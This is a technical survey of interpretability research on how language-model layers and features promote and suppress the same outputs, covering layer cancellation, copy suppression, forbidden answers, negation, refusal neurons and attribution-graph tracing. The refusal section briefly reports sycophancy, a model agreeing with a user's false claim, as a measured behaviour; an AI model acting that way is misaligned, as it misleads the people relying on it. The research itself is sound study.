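Two neighbouring layers could oppose each other because both respond to the same earlier signal. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size, and measured the cosine between the original contribution and the next layer's new output. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in its direction, partly restoring it. When they enlarged the contribution much further, the opposition began to weaken.

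This shows that the opposition depends on the earlier layer's output, as in the reactive wiring. It doesn't show that the later layer responds to that output in particular. The researchers find it unclear how it could, because the next layer reads the sum of everything written so far.

They therefore looked at which directions the next layer removes. They computed its Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in a layer's output for any small change in its input. From a symmetrised version of this matrix they obtained 4,096 directions, each with a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. If the input changes by a small vector $\Delta$ along one of these directions, the layer's response along the same direction is $\lambda\Delta$, and the stream ends up with

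$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1 + \lambda)\Delta$

along it. For such a change, $-\lambda$ is the cancelled fraction $f$. At $\lambda = -1$ the layer removes the change completely, at 0 it leaves it alone, and at 0.5 it makes it half as large again.

For 50 cases with a correction and 50 without, the researchers took the 50 directions in which the earlier layer contributed most. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in the cases with a correction, and around 0 in the others. A correcting layer therefore seems to remove some of what the earlier layer wrote and strengthen other parts, rather than just scale everything down. This could explain why the overall cosine is only moderately negative. The conference abstract calls the removed part small, whereas the 2026 version of the paper calls the strengthened part the smaller of the two.

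The fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance in the earlier contribution. Also, a Jacobian describes small changes. Its predictions were off by about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of the contribution, but the claim that the next layer reverses features *entirely* applies the Jacobian to the whole contribution.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were also negative, so the layer opposes changes in most directions. Some of the response in the scaling experiment may be this general damping. Repeating the experiment with equally large changes in other directions would help show how much.

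### Why a model would undo its own work

The oldest explanation is that later layers clear information the model no longer uses. This fits the gelu-4l head reasonably well, because the signal lasts a whole layer before it disappears. It explains opposition between neighbouring layers much less well, because clearing could remove signals of any age, yet layers further apart mostly don't oppose each other. Patrawala and colleagues also point out that removing information in the very next layer seems inefficient, because the information is then available for only one layer.

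Other measurements give some support to the clearing explanation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the whole stream instead of with the previous layer's output. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems, the outputs of most layers in the first half pointed against the stream. This switched sharply around the middle, and later layers strengthened what was already in the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets negative cosines in the same way, as the erasure of features. But the stream includes the previous layer's output, so opposition between neighbouring layers could by itself produce some of the opposition to the stream.

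The size of the effect also varies. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found middle-layer updates in Qwen3-8B-Base that were closer to perpendicular to the residual stream, or suppressive. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes middle-layer updates as nearly perpendicular to the stream.

Patrawala and colleagues prefer an explanation based on error correction, which they call "propose-and-reject". One layer writes several candidate features, and the next, which can gather more context through attention, removes the wrong ones. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". A layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would keep only "million". This would explain why corrections are selective and become more frequent as the context grows. However, the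 researchers say they didn't test this explanation. They didn't identify the features that layers remove or measure whether removing them improves the prediction.

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) provides separate evidence that models correct early mistakes. It reports that middle layers temporarily favour the wrong answer before late layers restore the right one, a pattern tested in 17 models by transplanting activations. But this correction happens late in the model, whereas the opposition between neighbouring layers is strongest earlier. The preference can also reverse without any cancellation, if support for the right answer grows.

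The third possibility is that cancellation is a side effect of how these models are built and trained. Each layer receives a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't show the stream's original length or how much the layer's output will change it. Layers might therefore learn to write too much, with the next layer trimming the excess. Patrawala and colleagues found this explanation insufficient. Simple trimming would shrink the whole contribution, which is not what the Jacobians show. The effect also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise each layer's output as well as or instead of its input, and it is even stronger in Gemma 2 than in its predecessor.

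The effect develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then grew stronger and spread. This happened despite weight decay, a penalty on large weights that might be expected to discourage layers from producing outputs that cancel. The researchers suspect that dropout may explain the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi-3, because both have it after their attention and MLP parts. Dropout may prevent the cancellation because randomly deleting pieces of two large opposing outputs during training stops them from cancelling cleanly. If dropout is the cause, models can apparently manage without the mechanism. But the two families also differ from the other five in other ways. The researchers propose a better test, which is to train models with changes that reduce the cancellation and see whether they predict text better or worse.

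Error correction seems the most promising explanation for the opposition between neighbouring layers, mainly because it accounts for why the opposition is selective. This is still a hypothesis, and even if the opposition is a side effect of training, it could correct some errors.

### Whole layers and single features

Cancellation between whole layers is probably a different phenomenon from the suppression of single features. The clearest evidence is GPT-2, which has the best-documented copy suppressor and many suppression neurons, but no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers. The two phenomena also occur at different depths. Suppression neurons are most common in the last layers, which also contain the known copy suppressors of GPT-2 small, while neighbouring layers oppose each other mainly in the first two-thirds of a model.

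Measurements on whole layers can also miss a suppressor completely. If one layer writes 100 orthogonal features of equal strength, and the next layer removes one of them and writes 99 new ones, the second layer cancels that one feature completely, but the cosine between the two layers' outputs is only −0.01. If the next layer removed 20 features and wrote 80 new ones, the cosine would be −0.2, about the value that Patrawala and colleagues found.

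The correction they measured could consist of many same-target pairs, each with its own feature, whose combined effect is visible at the level of the layer. It could equally consist of directions that correspond to nothing recognisable. They suggest using circuit tracing to break the correction down into features with a clear meaning.

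## Promotion and suppression in factual answers, instructions and refusals

Some tasks require a model to hold back a word it would otherwise predict, for example because it has already given that answer or because the prompt forbids it. Researchers have looked for push-pull circuits in such tasks in models larger than GPT-2 and found good examples. They found little evidence of suppression in some other tasks where it had seemed the obvious explanation.

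### Listing several right answers

A model asked to list three Chinese cities must name a different one after writing "Beijing". *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* considered two ways a model could avoid the repetition. It could steer its attention heads away from earlier answers so that nothing promotes "Beijing" again, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small redirect the name movers. Or it could promote every city that fits, including "Beijing", and then suppress those already listed. Only the second method involves a same-target pair, with "Beijing" as the target.

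The study used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two open chat models with 32 layers each. The prompts asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with a given actor, and the study kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. Llama-3 gave three correct cities for 122 of 168 countries, and Mistral did so for 116. Only about 10% to 15% of the song and film lists qualified, partly because scoring required an exact match with a reference title.

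The researchers then converted the output of every attention layer and every MLP layer into logits, at the position just before each answer. They followed the first token of the subject (such as "China") and of each of the three answers. On average over both models and all three topics, they found this order:

1. In the middle layers, attention raises the subject, which brings information about it to the position where the model predicts the next word.
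2. From the middle layers onwards, MLPs raise all three answers, including any the model has already given. They do so much more strongly than attention does.
3. From about layer 28, attention lowers the answers already given. MLPs also start to lower them at about this depth.
4. In the last layers, both attention and MLPs raise the answers again, especially the new ones.

This supports the second method, but it doesn't show which words in the prompt cause the promotion and which cause the suppression. To find out which words matter at all, the researchers used causal tracing. They added noise to the vectors of certain tokens to disrupt the prediction, then restored selected activations and measured how much of the next answer's probability came back. The recovery peaked at around 0.55 or higher both when they added noise to the subject and when they added it to the earlier answers, so the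 prediction depends on both.

To study attention, the researchers introduced Token Lens, which isolates the part of a layer's output that comes from attending to particular tokens. Because a head's output is a sum over tokens, they could keep only the terms for the chosen tokens and add them up over all the heads in the layer. When the chosen tokens were an earlier answer, this sum lowered that answer's logit in the late layers. The heads therefore suppress what they attend to, as in copy suppression. When the chosen tokens were the subject, the sum raised the subject's logit in the middle layers but lowered it from about layer 28, presumably because "China" is not a city in China.

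MLPs can't attend to other positions, so the researchers tested them indirectly by blocking attention from the last position to the earlier answers in every layer and comparing the MLPs' outputs with and without the block. With access to the earlier answers, late MLPs gave those answers lower logits and new answers higher ones, so an earlier answer helps the model recall others as well as causing its own suppression. The researchers conclude that MLPs amplify a suppression signal from attention. The experiment shows that the MLPs' suppression depends on attention to the earlier answers, but it can't show which signal the MLPs use because the block covered all layers at once.

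It also leaves open whether the heads around layer 28 are reactive suppressors. They might respond to the MLPs' promotion of "Beijing", or they might lower every answer on the list, however strongly the MLPs promote it.

The study looked at whether different heads promote and suppress tokens. It counted a head as promoting or suppressing if its effect on any of the four tokens was more than one standard deviation from the average for its layer. Heads that often promoted also often suppressed, which the study presents as a sign that promotion and suppression may not be independent. But a head with a large output will cross both thresholds more often, whatever its function, so the correlation could partly reflect output size.

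The evidence for promotion followed by suppression is good, since the pattern holds across two models and three topics. However, the study used only one prompt template per model and topic. It also left out incorrect lists, so it can't show whether models repeat themselves when suppression fails.

### When the prompt forbids the right answer

An instruction can also forbid the correct answer. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the group that studied indirect objects) told Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, to answer truthfully in one word but never to use a particular word. For the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", forbidding "California" creates a conflict, but forbidding "Florida" or "floor" does not.

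Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The researchers analysed only facts the model knew and for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold, so their results describe cases where the suppression works.

"Forbidden Facts" splits the final residual stream of Llama-2 7B into 1,057 components: the starting vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. To measure a component's direct effect on the right answer's log-odds, the paper takes its output from a run in which the right answer is forbidden and swaps it into the sum from a run in which a different word is forbidden, leaving all other outputs unchanged. Swapping the 35 strongest suppressors, 28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers, lowered the right answer's log-odds as much as swapping all 1,057 components. Llama-2 13B and 70B needed 36 and 34 components, even though they have many more in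 total.

The other 1,022 components in the smallest model include weaker suppressors and some heads that promoted the right answer when the model was told not to give it. If 35 components already produce the full effect, these two groups must roughly cancel each other out.

The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word an average of 19.6% of their attention, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads. They also tended to suppress the tokens they attended to. Measured from the weights, the difference between a head's effect on the token it attends to and its effect on other tokens averaged −1.22 for the top ten heads and +0.12 for the rest.

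But the suppressors differed in how much they attended to the forbidden word. Head 18.9, the strongest, gave it 57.1% of its attention. Head 31.27, the twelfth strongest component, gave it only 0.04%, so it must contribute in some other way. Another head, 19.13, attended to the forbidden word more than 31.27 did and had more suppressive weights, yet it was not among the 35. Searching only for heads that attend to a word and write against it would have missed 31.27 and included 19.13.

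The suppressors seem to respond partly to the model's prediction. They attended most to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, less when it was a related wrong answer such as "Florida", and least when it was unrelated, which is the order expected of a copy suppressor. In another test, the researchers combined the heads' queries from prompts that forbade the right answer with the keys of other forbidden words. The attention to these other words closely tracked the usual attention to the right answer, which suggests that the heads also attend to whatever word the prompt forbids. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where any one of these heads attends.

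They did find that the heads can suppress the wrong word. Head 27.29 tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt allows it. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model normally answered the bridge question with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers described the assistant as being "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. They then restored some outputs to what they had been without the extra words:

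| Outputs restored | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Strongest suppressing head | 37.3% |
| Three strongest heads | 59.9% |
| Three strongest heads and four MLP layers | 94.3% |

This is strong evidence that these components cause the suppression, since nothing in the instructions told the model to avoid "California". The same prompt change also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers found no version of it that worked on the largest model, but they had not examined that model's heads in the same detail.

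When the prompt forbids the right answer, the model usually outputs the next-best answer that isn't a variant of the forbidden one. For example, if "Football" is forbidden and the model's ranking is "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", it outputs "Tennis". The suppressors therefore seem to lower the forbidden word and its variants and leave the rest of the ranking mostly unchanged. Factual recall raises "California" while the suppressors lower it, so the two form a same-target pair.

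### When the context contradicts a fact

A prompt may also contain a false statement that contradicts a fact the model has learned. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". They used 10,000 such prompts, each based on a fact that the model completes correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of them.

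The logits of both answers rise through the layers, but the logit of the false answer, "Google", rises further and ends up higher than that of the true answer, "Apple". Attention contributes more to this lead than the MLPs do. The most active heads all attend to "Google", but some raise its logit and others lower it. The second group helps "Apple" mainly by lowering "Google" and does little to raise "Apple", so heads can raise the true answer relative to the false one without retrieving it. The two groups form a same-target pair with respect to "Google", and the second group is a helper with respect to "Apple".

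When Ortu and colleagues increased the attention that a few of these heads give to the false answer, the models gave the true answer up to about half the time. In GPT-2 small, the heads were 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had called negative name movers.

These heads could be lowering "Google" because it is wrong or because the model is about to copy it. Campregher and colleagues reproduced most of the original experiments and tested both explanations. If the heads suppress copying in general, they should lower even the right answer when the prompt contains it, which they should not do if they suppress only what the model represents as false. The results favoured general copy suppression. This suggests that the heads do not detect truth, and that their suppression improves accuracy only when the word the model is about to copy is false.

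The effect doesn't depend on the word "Redefine". The main heads in GPT-2 small still supported the same answer when the word was replaced with any of nine alternatives, including "Repeat" and "This is true", with only limited changes in strength. Strengthening the heads also increased the share of true answers for sentences with a different structure, though by varying amounts. In GPT-2 small, this share peaked when the attention was about ten times its normal value. Beyond that, the model increasingly gave neither answer.

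Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads work better on some kinds of facts than on others, and that this variation is greater in the larger model, Pythia-6.9B, than in GPT-2 small. This complicates the idea of general copy suppression, because a head that suppressed all copying equally would work about as well on every topic. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, since the two models also differ in design and training data.

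### Negation seems to work mostly by promotion

Negation is another task where suppression seems likely. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could raise the scores of all animals and then lower those of amphibians. *How Language Models Process Negation* compared this "suppression" hypothesis with a "construction" hypothesis, in which the model forms a representation of "not an amphibian" and then uses it to raise the scores of animals that fit.

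The study used 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a negation. Each pair had two candidate answers, one correct for each version. Six open models with roughly 7 billion parameters each chose the correct answer in 92% to 97% of cases without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of cases with it. Adding the negation still shifted their preference toward the correct answer 95% to 98% of the time. The models apparently process the negation, but something else often outweighs its effect.

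In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention in the early layers brings information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase, where a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention in the middle layers then passes the combined meaning to the last position. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy.

To find out what this attention writes, the study converted the outputs of layers 10 to 18 into logits and had a separate language model label the tokens. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer strongly raised tokens related to the negated concept. For example, "not gas" raised "solid", and "not located near the ocean" raised "inland". At least one layer strongly lowered tokens related to the original concept in only a little over 30% of examples. Both effects were most common at layer 14. These results are the main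 basis for the study's conclusion that promotion matters more than suppression.

This conclusion is plausible, but the percentages measure how often the tokens were recognisable, not how much each mechanism affects the answer. Far more words fit "not an amphibian" than fit "amphibian", so matches for the negated concept are easier to find. The labelling was also lenient in places. For example, "remaining" counted as evidence for "not biodegradable". The interventions on layer 14 removed its promotion and suppression together, so they can't show which one the model depends on.

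The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for features in later MLP layers that pass the signal on. They examined about 50 features in each of 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable ones that raise suitable answers. The tokens that these features lowered most were usually uninterpretable. This supports the construction hypothesis, though the 13 features came from only 8 of the prompts.

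The study's clearest example of opposition is between the processing of negation and what it calls "shortcut" attention heads in later layers. These heads raise the answer that would be right without the "not", probably because it is strongly associated with the topic. To test their effect, the researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. The models' accuracy on prompts with negation changed as follows:

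| Model | Intact | Late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |

The reported improvements are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they measured the improvements on. But the pattern is consistent, and accuracy on prompts without negation stayed close to normal.

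Where the middle layers lower the original answer and the shortcut heads raise it, the two form a same-target pair. Unlike in copy suppression, the middle layers act first, so they can't be responding to the shortcut heads. The study did not test whether the shortcut heads respond to the suppression.

OLMo 2 checkpoints suggest that the shortcut forms early in training. Accuracy on prompts with negation fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. *Copying Before Suppression* found a similar order on the indirect-object task.

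### A suppressor that did not turn up

The next negative result comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 weighs near rewards against distant ones. An appendix covers a simpler task, in which the model has to classify a goal as short-term or long-term. The correct answer is "short" for cooking dinner for the family and "long" for becoming a top chef in the city.

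They formed 160 pairs of such prompts, all of which the model classified correctly. For each pair, they copied activations from one prompt into the other, in both directions, and measured the change in each answer's log-probability. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position had no effect on the difference between the two log-probabilities in layers 0 to 19. The effect then grew quickly, reaching about 80% of its full size by layer 27. By the last layers, the original answer, now wrong, had lost nearly all its support.

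The researchers next copied only the attention outputs, one layer at a time. Layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the largest effects. In seven of the eight combinations of layer and direction, the effect on the right answer was at least four times as large as the effect on the wrong one. Attention seemed to promote the right answer but do little to suppress the wrong one, so the researchers guessed that the MLPs suppressed it.

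Their next experiment did not support this. The largest effect of an MLP layer was 0.131 of the full difference, compared with 0.308 for attention. In the main MLP layers, 27, 28 and 31, the effect was again larger on the right answer than on the wrong one. In one direction, layers 27 and 28 made the wrong answer slightly more likely. No single MLP layer produced a drop in the wrong answer close in size to the late drop. Rios-Sialer and colleagues concluded that the late drop builds up from many small contributions by both attention and MLPs.

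Log-probabilities are poorly suited to finding a suppressor. Suppose two answers share all the probability and the wrong one leads by 5 logits. A component that reduces the lead to 3 increases the right answer's log-probability by 1.96 and decreases the wrong answer's by only 0.04. These figures are the same whether it raised the right answer's logit by 2 or lowered the wrong answer's by 2. The wrong answer's log-probability falls substantially only when the right answer catches up. Softmax alone could therefore produce both main observations, that single layers seem mostly to promote and that the wrong answer drops late.

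The real situation is less extreme, because other words had some of the probability too. In one direction, layers 27 and 28 made both answers more likely at once, which would be impossible if the two answers held all the probability. But the experiment still can't rule out suppressors, and measuring each answer's logit separately would be a better test. The results on this task give no support to the researchers' expectation that attention would promote and MLPs would suppress.

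The wrong answer lost three quarters of its support by layer 27 when it was "long", but not until layer 31 when it was "short". This difference may be related to the model's mistakes, since all 15 of its clear errors were answers of "short" when the goal was long-term. The link is untested, and all the prompts used a single template.

### Refusals and the term "push-pull"

Liu and colleagues, who use the term "push-pull", studied how Qwen3-4B refuses harmful requests. Out of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons, they identified 50 that strongly affect whether a reply begins like a refusal or like a compliant answer. The next section covers the "can't answer" features in Claude, which instead concern questions that the model may not know enough to answer.

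Of these neurons, 22 reportedly promote refusal and 28 suppress compliance, which is push-pull in the two-answer sense. The two groups seem to work largely independently, because the effect of disabling both differed by only 12.6% from the sum of the effects of disabling each alone.

The division into two groups is less certain than the reported numbers make it seem. The study measures the average logit of words that typically begin a refusal, minus the average for words that begin a compliant answer. Like the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", this measure can't distinguish the two groups. The paper also explains the negative sign of the 28 neurons inconsistently, in one place as pushing towards compliance and in another as suppressing it. If the first explanation were right for some of them, those neurons would work against the other group. Measuring the effect on each set of words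 separately would show whether the division is correct.

The neurons appear to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Without them, the model changed the form of its reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The researchers classed only three replies as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In a much smaller test, however, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as changing to compliance, so the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as compliance.

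The same approach, applied to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B, found neurons that mattered causally for only two. Disabling the selected neurons reduced the measured preference by 64% for refusals and by 80% for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. Disabling them had no effect on the other six behaviours: the choice between English and Chinese, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, mathematics, tool use and writing code. This was true even though the neurons selected for those six responded strongly to the relevant change in the prompt.

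Liu and colleagues propose that such neurons exist only if two conditions hold. First, the training that turns a language model into a chatbot must work against a tendency from its original training on text. For example, a model trained only on text tends to go along with requests, and later training teaches it to refuse some. Second, this opposition must be concentrated in MLP neurons rather than spread across attention and other parts of the network.

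The conditions fit the eight results, but only two of the results are positive, and the researchers seem to have arrived at the conditions after seeing them. They cite tool use to show that the first condition is not enough by itself, saying that tool use opposes the original training but runs through attention. But their table of the eight behaviours lists tool use as not opposing the original training. Refusals also differ between models. In Gemma-2-9B, disabling the neurons that the method identified did not change the preference for refusing, however many the researchers disabled. The two-group structure in Qwen3-4B therefore does not explain how language models in general refuse.

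## How a pair of opposing features is traced back through the layers

To find out whether two components with opposite effects on the same target are connected, researchers start from the target and work back through the layers to see what activates each one. Path patching does this for whole attention heads, but most heads and MLP layers have many unrelated roles, so more recent methods trace individual features. These methods need a way to split the model's activations into features and a formula for how much one feature contributes to another.

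### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, and computes

$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the two $b$ terms are constants. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has two vectors of its own. The encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$, and the decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

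$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises activity, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active on any one token.

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how the model turned one vector into the next. Between the features of two layers there is an MLP with thousands of neurons, and the effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on which of those neurons the current text activates. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this with transcoders. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but training compares its output with the MLP's output instead of with its own input:

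$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$

A transcoder is a wider substitute for the MLP. Its features read from and write to the residual stream, as neurons do, but fewer are active at once. To check whether the features made sense, the researchers mixed 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an autoencoder and judged each one without knowing its source. They found recognisable patterns in the activating texts for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

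A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended the idea to several layers at once. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$

Cross-layer transcoders make the traced paths shorter. On a prompt that matched capitals with countries, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, most of which only passed the signal on. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

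The same shortcut could hide a push-pull circuit. Suppose a feature in layer 5 writes a signal and the MLP in layer 8 removes 60% of it. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce this by giving the layer 5 feature a decoder vector for layer 8 that points the opposite way. The total output would be right, but the suppressor would have no feature of its own. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their transcoder can have a different causal structure from the model it imitates, though they discuss this for features that amplify each other, not for suppressors.

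### How much one feature contributes to another

Let $P$ be an active feature and $T$ a feature in a later layer at the same token position. The direct contribution of $P$ to $T$ is

$A_{P \to T} = a_P\,\left(w_{\text{dec}}^{P} \cdot w_{\text{enc}}^{T}\right)$

This is the source's activation times the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. It has the same form as the earlier formula for two neurons. $P$ raises $T$ if the dot product is positive and lowers it if the dot product is negative. The dot product doesn't change after training, so only $a_P$ depends on the text.

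The formula is exact only if two things stay fixed at their values from the undisturbed run. One is the divisor in the normalisation step, which is absorbed into the dot product here. The other is attention. If $P$ is active at an earlier token, an attention head has to carry its signal to $T$, and the contribution becomes

$A_{P \to T} = a_P\,\alpha\,\left(w_{\text{enc}}^{T} \cdot W_{OV}\, w_{\text{dec}}^{P}\right)$

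where $\alpha$ is the weight that the head gives to the earlier position. A signal can travel through several heads, side by side or one after another, and the full contribution is the sum over all these routes.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the contributions to $T$ add up exactly to the input to its activation function, which determines whether $T$ is active. The sum includes the tokens' starting vectors, some constants, and error terms, which are the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder did not reproduce. Adding the errors back makes the substitute model match the original on that prompt. But researchers can't interpret an error term or trace it further back, so a path that reaches one ends there.

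### The procedure, with an example

To trace a pair on one prompt, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a target, which can be a feature or the logit of a word, at one token position.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record the feature activations, attention weights and normalisation constants.
3. Compute the signed contribution of every earlier active feature to the target.
4. Keep the strongest contributions of both signs.
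5. Treat each feature kept as a new target and repeat, until the paths reach the input tokens.

The result is an attribution graph, in which the features are nodes and the contributions are edges.

Suppose two features contribute strongly to the target $T$. Feature $P$ has an activation of 2.0 and a dot product of 1.5 with $T$, so it adds 3.0. Feature $S$ has an activation of 1.2 and a dot product of −1.5 with $T$, so it subtracts 1.8. The next round of the trace takes $S$ as the target. $P$ has a dot product of 0.6 with $S$, so it contributes 1.2, which is all of the input to $S$.

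$P$ affects $T$ by two routes. The direct route adds 3.0, and the route through $S$ contributes

$2.0 \times 0.6 \times (-1.5) = -1.8$

The total effect of $P$ on $T$ is therefore 1.2, less than half its direct edge. The numbers match the earlier example with words A and B, but here the edge from $P$ to $S$ shows why the suppressor is active, so $S$ is a reactive suppressor.

If some earlier feature $U$ instead activated both $P$ and $S$, and $P$ had no edge to $S$, then $S$ would be a shared-input suppressor. $P$'s total effect would then be the full 3.0, and $U$'s would be 1.2. If $S$ were an eraser, the graph would have the same edges as for a reactive suppressor, but $P$ would also have strong edges to other features in the layers before $S$ removes its signal.

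The edges hold only for the activations on that prompt. The features of Ameisen and colleagues have a threshold below which they are inactive. If the threshold of $S$ is 0.5, the input to $T$ changes as follows when $P$ becomes weaker:

| Activation of P | Direct contribution of P | Contribution of S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +3.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | +1.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | +1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

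When $P$ is at 0.8, it contributes only 0.48 to $S$. This is too little to activate $S$, so the pull disappears and the total doubles to 1.2. Scaling down the original edges would have given a total of 0.48.

### Which contributions to keep

Step 4 matters more for push-pull circuits than for most others. A method that ranks contributions by their signed value will put −1.8 below +0.1 and discard the −1.8. The pseudocode published by Dunefsky and colleagues ranks them this way, keeping a fixed number of the highest attributions without taking absolute values. This is reasonable for finding what activates a feature, but it can drop even a strong suppressor.

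Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights. They scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to one, multiply the edges along every path to the output, and add up the paths to get each node's influence. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which is typically about a tenth of the nodes. They mention an alternative, setting negative edges to zero, which would remove suppressors altogether.

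A strong suppressor can survive this kind of pruning, but the influence score has no sign. In the example, $P$ supplies 62.5% of the absolute input to $T$ and $S$ supplies 37.5%. Because $P$ is the only input to $S$, the route through $S$ also counts toward the influence of $P$ on $T$, which comes to 100%. A high score therefore means that much of the computation passes through a feature, but the signed edges are still needed to tell whether the feature raises or lowers the target.

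The researchers tested the score by switching off features on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. The score and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. This supports the graphs well in general, but the comparison also used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect.

One of their graphs contains a small same-target pair. In it, an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of sports in general, including "football". Another runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The pair's shared target is "football", which the general sport features promote and the basketball features suppress.

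This pair doesn't appear to be reactive. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a comparatively small effect on the other group, so the two paths run largely in parallel. The pull on "football" comes from the model's recall of the right answer, not from detecting that the model is about to answer "football".

### Other ways to trace features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, work with autoencoders instead of transcoders. They begin with a measure $m$ of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They then ask how much $m$ would change on one prompt if a feature had its activation from the other. Running the model again for each of many thousands of features would take too long, so they estimate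 the change from the gradient:

$\Delta m \approx \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}\right)$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature. For better accuracy, the method averages this gradient over ten points between the two activations. It keeps the features with the largest estimated effects in absolute value, then estimates and filters the connections between them in a similar way. If there is only one prompt, it estimates the effect of setting each activation to zero.

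This measures a feature's total effect, whereas an edge in an attribution graph measures its direct effect. In the earlier example, removing the promoter $P$ lowers the input to $T$ by 1.2, and removing the suppressor $S$ raises it by 1.8. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore keep $S$ and discard $P$. If $S$ cancelled everything that $P$ wrote, $P$ would have no estimated effect. The method is thus good at finding suppressors but can miss the promoters they act on. Averaging over many prompts may also hide a feature that pushes on some prompts and pulls on others.

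Another approach is to match features across layers by cosine similarity. Each layer's autoencoder learns its own dictionary, so a feature in layer 6 has no labelled counterpart in layer 7. Researchers can compare its decoder vector with every decoder vector in layer 7 and take the closest match. This needs no prompts or further model runs, and is a quick way to follow a signal that persists through many layers. But two features can point in the same direction without either affecting the other, and a signal that seems to disappear may continue as several smaller features.

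Matching can also miss suppressors. An autoencoder on the residual stream describes the sum of everything the layers have written. If layer 7 removes 60% of a signal, the matched feature's activation drops from 2.0 to 0.8, and there may be no separate feature for the removal. A transcoder can give the removal its own feature because it models what the MLP adds. Ameisen and colleagues make the general point that autoencoders decompose representations rather than computations.

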